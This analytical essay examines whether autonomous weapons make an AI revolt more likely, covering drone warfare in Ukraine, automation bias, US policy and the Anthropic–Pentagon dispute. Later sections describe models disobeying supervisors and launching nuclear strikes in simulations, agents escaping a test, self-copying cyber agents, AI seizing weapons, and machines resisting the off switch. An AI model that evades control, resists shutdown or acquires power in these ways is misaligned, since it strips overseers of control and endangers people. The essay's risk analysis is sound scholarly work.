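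Drones are also cheap enough to outnumber the people available to direct them. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, Serhii Skoryk of the Kyiv electronic-warfare company Kvertus says a missile costs perhaps a million dollars, and the same money buys 10,000 drones. Elsewhere the article gives a price of a few hundred dollars per drone, at which a million dollars would buy a few thousand. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check a target would take more than eight hours to check one for each of 1,000 drones. Drones that work together are even harder to direct. Scharre compares them to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which no human team could coordinate but a swarm of machines might.

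Armies that are short of soldiers have a further reason to automate. Ukraine wants unmanned systems to reduce its soldiers' direct part in the fighting, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Remote control keeps pilots away from the front, but each drone in the air still needs a trained person. If one person can supervise ten drones, the army frees nine pilots. This favours moving people from in the loop to on the loop, but does not require removing them altogether.

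Fear of falling behind a rival also pushes armed forces to automate. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made bad decisions, but faster. Scharre says an army that distrusts the machines might adopt them anyway to keep up, as trading firms did when their competitors automated. But he also says that what works on the battlefield decides how armies change, and that they can choose how to use a technology. An army would therefore have little reason to copy a rival whose fast machines keep hitting the wrong targets.

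### How approval can become empty

A human can approve every attack and still have little influence over any of them, usually because of automation bias. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* defines this as accepting a computer's decision over contradictory evidence or one's own perceptions.

Suppose software now marks the fuel trucks for the pilot from the first version of the strike, and she only has to press a button to confirm each one. She checks the first 50 carefully, and the software is right each time. By the 51st, she presses the button almost at once. If that truck carries milk, the clue may not be on her screen, because the software also selects what she sees. A human is still in the loop, but the outcome would have been the same without her.

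Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Computer Weekly that this is hard to overcome because the person overseeing the system comes to rely on its analysis. She described the resulting killing as "workflow management". Peter Burt of the research group Drone Wars UK said that if a weapon automates too many functions, its operators may be unable to monitor it properly or override it. The law professor Rebecca Crootof said that everyone can support keeping humans in the loop while disagreeing about what it means in practice.

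There is some civilian evidence of automation bias. Scharre mentions fatal accidents in the early years of Tesla's Autopilot, when drivers trusted the car too much. An army can counter this tendency by giving the operator another source of information and enough time to use it. A rough test of whether operators are checking the software's suggestions is how often they reject them, since they should reject some unless the software is perfect.

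### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they contained Jetson Orin minicomputers made by the American company Nvidia. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for the kinds of targets it could recognize.

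Human operators sent the drone to the petrol station, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Software that recognized objects such as propane tanks then chose the exact point to hit. Before reaching it, the drone failed to clear a block of flats, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The people therefore died because the drone flew badly, which a piloted drone can also do. Nobody could have called it off in flight, but whether it was "fully autonomous", as most headlines put it, depends on whether the target was the tank, which a machine selected, or the petrol station, which a person selected. If it was the petrol station, the drone looks closer to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, which covers weapons that attack only targets or groups of targets an operator has selected.

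The account also rests largely on officials and experts from Ukraine, one side in the war. They showed reporters two other drones from the attack, both largely intact, and Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the reporters' photographs were its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The missing antennas and readable code still make the account believable, and investigators had found similar wreckage before July.

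Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) made a broader claim, reporting that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both claims are limited to Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Computer Weekly also cites a UN experts' report suggesting that a Turkish-made autonomous drone hunted fighters in Libya in 2020.

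Russia had already been using another self-targeting drone, the V2U, in combat since February 2025. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that V2Us have selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. According to CSIS, which published the report, Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them.

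These weapons are still a small part of the war. Drones cause about 70% of its deaths and injuries, according to an estimate quoted by IEEE Spectrum, but Scharre said in late 2025 that people controlled most of the drones remotely. Russia began its AI-guided Molniya flights only in May 2026, and Ukraine has been testing its own system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have already put up roughly 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

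### Software that proposes targets

Analysis and target selection have changed faster than the weapons themselves. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, a figure that Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy gave Gulf News as an example of how AI has helped militaries generate more targets. The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

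De Roucy-Rochegonde asks what supervision would ensure that an operator is exercising judgement and not just providing "a rubber stamp". Judging how much thought went into the approvals requires knowing how many people reviewed the targets and what information they had, as well as how many targets there were. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds, but ten officers sharing the work around the clock would each have over 14 minutes per target. Analysts may also have picked out many of the 1,000 by hand months earlier.

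Armed forces also use general-purpose AI models for tasks other than operating weapons. Anthropic has said that American national security agencies use its Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service says news reports link Claude to the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A model that only summarizes intelligence can still influence the people who select and attack targets.

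### American policy

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. The main directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a weapon's use. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

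When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, an official told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. The revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a further update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

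Many senior officers nevertheless talk as if a human must stay in the loop. Scharre attributes this to a healthy scepticism about AI, and says it is a strong belief within the armed forces but not official policy. The belief does restrain automation, but new generals who do not share it could weaken that restraint without changing the rules.

Other countries set different limits. France says a human must remain in the decision-making loop and bans lethal autonomous weapons, but permits "partially autonomous" ones. Russia told the UN in 2023 that it was not overly concerned about keeping total direct control, according to Computer Weekly. States have yet to agree on a treaty.

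### American spending

The Pentagon's Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group started in late 2025 with $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much and slightly more than it requested for the whole Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, and that the United States now needed quantity as well as quality. The Pentagon aims to activate the command by 1 October 2027 and give it unusual authority to buy and deploy autonomous systems.

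Congress has not approved the money. *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Hegseth said in October that about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems would come from a $350 billion defence request. The House of Representatives, however, had passed a budget resolution with only $60 billion toward that request, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the new command's start-up money depends on the same uncertain bill. The leaders of the armed services committees in Congress have also warned against such a large reorganization without a clear strategy. The request is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but Congress may not fund all of it.

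### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

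Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. Better technology could remove that objection.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, added that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern has some merit, since a commander needs to know that software will not block a legal order during a mission. But both sides know in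 advance about a limit they have written into a contract, and a customer who dislikes it can buy from another supplier.

Besides buying from another company, the government took action against Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts because the firm might, for example, expose them to spying or sabotage, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, wrote in April that the impetus was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses.

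The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives.

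Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

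The dispute matters less to the armament premise than the publicity suggests. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia ran an image-recognition program on a computer worth a few hundred dollars. Armies could still build drones like it if every leading AI company refused to help build autonomous weapons.

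### The sceptics' case

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, considers fully automated war an illusion. In his book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he argues that armed forces use AI mainly to process data for intelligence, planning and targeting, and that it assists commanders and their staffs without replacing them.

Events in Ukraine mostly support his view. Even in the Zaporizhzhia attack, people chose the city and the petrol station, loaded the maps and launched the drones in waves. No army comes close to handing a whole campaign to machines. But the argument for a revolt requires only that machines control enough force to overpower people, which could happen while thousands of humans still worked at an army's headquarters. King's staff officers also protect human control only to the extent that they question the software's output.

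Scharre doubts that countries are in an AI arms race. He told Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, a smaller share than he would expect in a race. He sees an "adoption competition" instead, in which the winner is the armed force that works out how to use the technology, as armies once had to do with tanks. He expects any shift to machine-speed warfare to take decades.

The 2027 request complicates the first point but does not refute it. The $54.6 billion would be about 3.6% of a proposed $1.5 trillion in defence spending, but it covers drones and other autonomous systems as well as the AI in them, so it is not comparable with Scharre's 1%. A small budget share also does not mean that machines do little of the fighting. Jetson Orin modules start at $249, and drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine although each costs far less than a missile.

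Scharre's second, more useful point is that armies competing over adoption have to find out what their machines do well, and can decide to keep people in charge where human judgement works better. This undermines the claim that rivalry must drive every army to full autonomy, but the pressure remains because rivals have a reason to copy what succeeds.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a particular attack. If wreckage shows that a drone had no antenna, that is good evidence that nobody could steer it after launch, but it does not show how precisely someone had chosen the target beforehand. Finding an antenna does not prove that anyone was watching the video. Footage of an explosion usually does not show how the target was selected.

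To judge how armies use targeting software, outsiders would need records of what it recommended, how long an officer looked at each recommendation and how many the officer rejected. Armies keep such records secret, if they keep them at all. Public statements are not neutral, since a government accused of killing civilians has reason to stress that humans decide, its enemy has reason to stress the role of machines, and manufacturers like to advertise autonomy. American law requires the Pentagon to report to congressional committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so some lawmakers should learn more than the public does. The military's assurance that humans make the final calls in the Iran war could be true of every strike even if some of those humans barely looked at what the software recommended.

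## Whether armed machines make a revolt more likely

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had only the aims people had given it, and so would ten thousand copies. An army could use such machines for every attack without bringing a revolt any closer, so an argument from armament to revolt needs another premise to connect them.

Writers have proposed four connections between armed machines and a revolt. Automated forces might react to each other and start a war that nobody ordered. An AI system with aims of its own might seize the weapons. Commanders might hand over so many decisions to machines that they lose control of their forces. An AI that improves itself might build weapons to use against its rivals. Some of these would be accidents and others human crimes, rather than revolts.

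### Escalation at machine speed

Suppose two hostile countries each let software run the defences along their shared border. The software ranks military actions from 1 to 5: a patrol, a radar lock, jamming, shooting down drones, and a strike on launch sites. Both armies have set their software to respond one level above the other side's current action, because the side that lags when the shooting starts may lose its launchers.

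One night the wind carries an eastern drone over the line. The western software locks its radar on the drone. The eastern software jams the radar, the western software shoots down the drones within reach, and the eastern software fires at the western launch sites. If each step takes half a second, the two countries go from peace to war in two seconds, while the duty officers are still reading the first alert.

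Neither program malfunctioned. Each army could have tested its own program for years without finding the problem, because the problem comes from how the two rules interact, and each army keeps its rule secret.

Scharre calls this a flash war, after the flash crashes that happen when share-trading programs react to one another faster than people can intervene. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices swing too far. Scharre told Rodriguez that war has no good equivalent, since nobody can call a timeout.

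*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing that it is crossing a rival's red line. In the border war, the drone's crossing was accidental because nobody meant to send it across. The lock-on was inadvertent escalation because the western army intended its software to lock on to intruders but did not know what that would set off.

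A flash war can happen only if both armies let software fire without human approval and neither sets a low enough limit on how far the software can escalate. If the western army had required an officer's consent before shooting, the escalation would have stopped at jamming. Fighting also slows down after the first seconds, because missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers need reloading, which gives people some chance to step in.

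A flash war could be terrible, but it would be an accident rather than a revolt, because the machines on both sides would have operated as instructed and the surviving governments would still control them.

### Petrov and Perimeter

Such an accident would do the most harm if it involved nuclear weapons. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Procedure required Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, to report an attack to his superiors. He had a "funny feeling" about the warning, reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and treated it as a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

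In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe Petrov's decision not to pass on the 1983 warning as a kind of disobedience in a system that favoured protocol and efficiency. A program in his place that did exactly what its makers wanted would have passed the warning on. The danger in that case was too much obedience, rather than the disobedience people usually fear from machines.

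Scharre doubts that a better program could have made Petrov's judgement, because nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training. A programmer could have added a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack, but only after thinking of that case in advance. Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet system from the same decade that estimated the likelihood of an American attack from signs such as the stocks in blood banks. KGB agents filled the system with bogus data because the KGB judged them on the information they brought in.

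But Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human judgement than people often suggest. He acted on a hunch, and another officer might have followed procedure. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so nobody knows whether a report from him would have led to war. Horowitz and colleagues also expect that automation, if armed forces use it well, could reduce nuclear accidents and give leaders more time to think.

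The Soviet system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", is a harder case, because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it was only partly automatic. Leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communications from the high command had stopped, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a bunker. Writers still disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed it, and to what extent.

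*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for such systems. They strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, and they reduce the risk of missing a real attack. A leader who trusts the system can also wait when a warning looks doubtful, since retaliation no longer depends on her surviving the next half hour. The case against them is that a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and fewer people would be in a position to act as Petrov did.

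All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control. They cite the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch, and think automation might tempt weaker states that are losing ground.

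If Perimeter had fired by mistake, the result would have been a catastrophic accident rather than a revolt, because the system would have been carrying out an order that Soviet leaders had given in advance.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter followed fixed rules. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would handle a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

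In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from a list of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by one up to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

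At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

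GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly by holding back, but won six of the eight with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, which is a good reason to distrust any single safety test.

However, the 95% figure is a poor guide to what the same models would do in a real crisis. Under the rules, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model trying to win had a reason to escalate. Payne based the two countries on the Cold War superpowers and told the models that one leader was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. No humans played the same games for comparison, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. The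 language used may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every simulation in English, and it found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, although the models chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

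Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from the number of choices in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules and from the way each side's moves provoked the other, which a single question cannot reproduce.

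Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a commander who asked twice could get opposite advice.

Both studies are about bad decisions made on a state's behalf, not disobedience to it. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment that comes closer to a revolt. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in simulations and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. That would be an active loss of control, but a model that bombs the enemy without permission has not tried to take power from its own government.

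### Weapons in the hands of a misaligned system

A full revolt becomes possible if a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, takes control of weapons that people have built. It would have to reach the weapons and get them to accept its orders before people could cut it off, and then keep control. Building more drones increases the force available to a system that already has a reason to attempt this, but does not give any system that reason.

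An army might give an AI agent access to weapons, for example by letting it assign targets to a whole fleet. Otherwise the AI would have to break in. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger cite an earlier argument that an AI would probably not build its own military infrastructure, because people would notice, and would be more likely to seize existing nuclear weapons or build small, sophisticated ones.

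Autonomy can make a weapon harder to hijack. A remote-controlled drone takes commands over a radio link, so an intruder who takes over the link can control the drone. Russia's antenna-less Molniya drones had no such link, so an intruder could not have redirected them in flight and would have had to change their software before launch.

The networks that connect weapons to headquarters are the weak points, and they are growing. An American programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces also aims to include nuclear command and control, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Physical limits still constrain an intruder, because people charge, arm and launch most drones. An intruder that captured ten thousand drones without their ground crews could use each one at most once.

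AI systems may also be used to break in. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military* describes a warning by Dubber and Lazar (2025) about military cyber agents, which would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks by themselves. Such an agent would be difficult to switch off by design, because it could copy itself, spread across many machines and restore the parts that defenders removed, whereas a drone eventually runs out of fuel. Dubber and Lazar argue that AI can already help with every stage of such an attack and that the only remaining work is to join the stages together.

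Scharre expects AI to spread faster in cyberwarfare than in physical combat, because software does not depend on factories and supply lines. In late 2025 he said that malicious programs already spread by themselves, but that people still wrote the changes that helped them evade defenders.

People could use the same methods. MINT Research also summarizes work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), who warn that a small group could use AI to redirect military systems outside the legitimate chain of command. An officer whose drones had stopped responding might be unable to tell such a coup from a machine revolt. A coup also seems the nearer danger, since many people already want to seize power.

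### When commanders stop commanding

Humans could also gradually lose control of armed machines without any break-in. Fujimoto and Benz apply the idea of gradual disempowerment to armed forces. They expect military leaders to replace human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems, partly because refusing may look irresponsible. Oversight then fails much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and in the extreme case a state might put its military AI ahead of human welfare.

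The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined something similar in 1959. In a passage that Turchin and Denkenberger translate, a character predicts that the United States and the Soviet Union will each build an electronic brain to direct their strategy. Each brain first demands to be made bigger, then asks for money and steel. Parliaments lose their say because the other side might pull ahead while they debate.

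This passive loss of control would become a takeover only if armed forces lost the ability to fight without the systems and no later government could restore it. That condition is hard to meet, because armies train to keep fighting when their communications fail and have a chain of command to settle who has authority. But skills fade, and as Warwick pointed out, a country at war has the most to lose by switching its systems off.

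Fujimoto and Benz do not measure how far this has gone, and they say the idea still needs a formal framework before anyone can detect the process early. The steps are plausible, but it is still a conjecture that they end in a loss of command.

An automated army would probably first benefit whoever commands it, since the machines would not refuse orders. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI can leave room for disobedience like Petrov's and, if it cannot, whether anyone should build it. They also suggest that each country might do best to insist that its *enemies* keep humans in control, because it would otherwise face machines that optimize for military objectives without compassion.

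### An AI that arms itself

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI could become a military power even if nobody designed it as one. They consider a self-improving system whose goal has no limits in space or time, such as making as many people happy as possible. Anyone who could interfere with that goal would be a possible enemy, including the system's owners, governments, other teams building AI, other AIs and even rivals that do not exist yet. The system would need power over all of them, so it would arm itself. They think this applies even to a benevolent AI, and that a system with more modest aims would also have to arm itself or lose to those that did.

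They define arming very broadly, as creating anything that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation. Their examples of hostile acts include late-night phone calls to intimidate rival researchers. This definition makes the thesis easier to accept, but under it an AI could "militarize" without any ordinary weapons.

The thesis depends heavily on the AI having an unlimited goal. A system whose only task is to keep a port running until Friday has little to gain from conquering the world. The thesis also depends on the AI having rivals of similar strength. If one AI suddenly moved far ahead of the others, it might defeat them with little visible force. If progress were slower, several AIs would appear at about the same time and have more reason to build destructive weapons.

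Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate how close such a race could be by imagining 1,000 teams whose successes fall at random over one year, which would leave about eight hours between the first and the second. They admit that most teams working on AI are not trying to build general intelligence. They also allow that AIs with compatible goals might cooperate or merge instead of fighting, even if they are close rivals.

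Their chapter also contains a good argument against an early revolt. An AI that turned on its owners would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small program focused on the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes a larger program and a long period of internal work. The AI would also make enemies of the people best placed to help it. They therefore expect a system that works with its owners, most likely a military organization, to do better than one that rebels. The AI and its owners might take over the world together, and the AI might turn on them afterwards.

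On this account, the danger begins with people using a machine to commit a crime, and any revolt comes last. Turchin and Denkenberger write that an AI-driven attempt to take over the world "may be inevitable", but they end by listing alternatives, including global bans and a world with so many AIs that none can dominate.

### Haste in smaller wars

War could also make a loss of control more likely by encouraging people to take risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China would lead both to neglect safety. They treat losing control of AI as a separate danger from war between the two countries.

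Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make a related argument about civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not between great powers. A side that is losing may deploy an AI system before checking it properly. A government short of officials may give the system information and authority it would otherwise withhold. If the system goes wrong in a war zone, outsiders may not notice, may not know who is responsible and may be unable to reach it to shut it down. Such wars are common. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

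Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little direct historical or empirical evidence" on how conflict affects the chance of losing control, and they decline to quantify the effect. Their argument assumes that smaller states and armed groups will obtain AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. War may also make commanders more cautious, since people whose lives depend on a machine may prefer a reliable one to a clever one. The autonomous drones in Ukraine do not provide a test of the argument, because their software is too narrow to have hidden aims.

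### Whether weapons are the main danger

Most military machines are poorly suited to revolt. They do one narrow job, and a program that recognizes propane tanks cannot form or hide a plan. Armies want weapons that obey, and they test them before issuing them. The world's weapons also belong to rival states. An AI that captured every American drone would still face the forces of Russia and China, and all three countries have spent decades defending their networks against one another's hackers.

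These protections vary in strength. Narrow software helps little when armies also use general-purpose models for planning and intelligence. Tests cannot fully reproduce a surprise attack or an enemy's secret software, and obedience helps only if the order is genuine and sensible. The division among rivals is the strongest protection against a takeover, because one would require more than a single break-in. But it does nothing to prevent a flash war, which can happen only between rivals.

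Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that autonomous weapons may be the safest part of military AI. They place these weapons at the lowest level of a larger system that also includes strategic planning, nuclear early warning, weapons design and cyberweapons, and they think any of those other parts could fail catastrophically. For example, a planning system could wrongly advise a first strike even if it controlled no weapons itself. MINT Research similarly argues that the debate focuses too much on drones and targeting and too little on cyber operations. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in 2026 had no weapons or military connections.

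It is also unclear how much weapons would help an AI that did want power. If it could break into the command networks of several armies and stay there, it could probably also get into banks, power grids and companies, and might gain more from those. An AI that could not break in would be unable to use the drones. Weapons matter most for an AI whose ability to break in lies between those extremes, or for one that an army has already put in charge of them.

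## Whether machines would have a motive to take power

An AI that could seize an army's drones would also need a reason to do it. Like Whitby and Oliver, other sceptics suspect that people who expect machines to have one are projecting human motives onto them. Humans crave rank and territory because natural selection favoured ancestors who fought for them. On this view, machines have no reason to want power, however intelligent they become, because they did not evolve. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in 2019, as Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?*.

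The philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*. He thinks the word "goal" covers two different things. An animal has drives that persist in every situation, along with a deep impulse to stay alive. A program's goal is a narrow target for the task at hand, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. He makes a similar distinction about deception. A moth doesn't understand its deceptive wing markings, but they help its genes spread. A chatbot that misleads a user gains nothing comparable, so he calls this only the appearance of deception.

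This is a good objection to the idea that a machine might hate people, but a weaker one to the idea that it might work against them, because a narrow goal can be enough to make it do so. Boudry's contrast also fits chatbots better than AI agents, which can keep working for hours or days after someone gives them a task.

### A reason to resist the off switch

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also dismisses the film plot in which machines become conscious and evil, calling it "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*. He worries instead about a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people want.

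Suppose a robot has a single instruction, to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it will fail. Disabling the off switch therefore makes success more likely, and so does getting rid of anyone who might interfere. A robot that can predict these effects would have a reason to do both, even without a fear of death or a built-in survival instinct.

Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise. Nick Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

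*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's five such aims as self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. His usual example, a machine that exists only to make paperclips, shows how each would follow. The machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then make no paperclips. If someone changed its goal to reducing the number of paperclips, there would probably be fewer of them, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Better reasoning and technology would raise output, as would more steel and electricity. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had imagined a similar case, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the whole planet, people included, into computing equipment.

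Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds roughly that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. On this view, a machine could be clever enough to take power without seeing that it was wrong, because being good at finding means to an end does not guarantee any particular end. Boudry is not persuaded, and writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together.

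The coffee robot example depends on the strong assumption that the robot cares about nothing except coffee. If it also cared even moderately about not hurting people, killing the owner would be a bad plan by its own standards. The example shows that a harmless goal *can* give a machine a reason to resist people. Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to work out mathematically whether most goals would.

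### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a standard model called a Markov decision process. An agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. The agent is "optimal" if it always acts to collect the most reward it can. The scores stand for its goal, so researchers can study what most goals lead to by studying what most sets of scores lead to.

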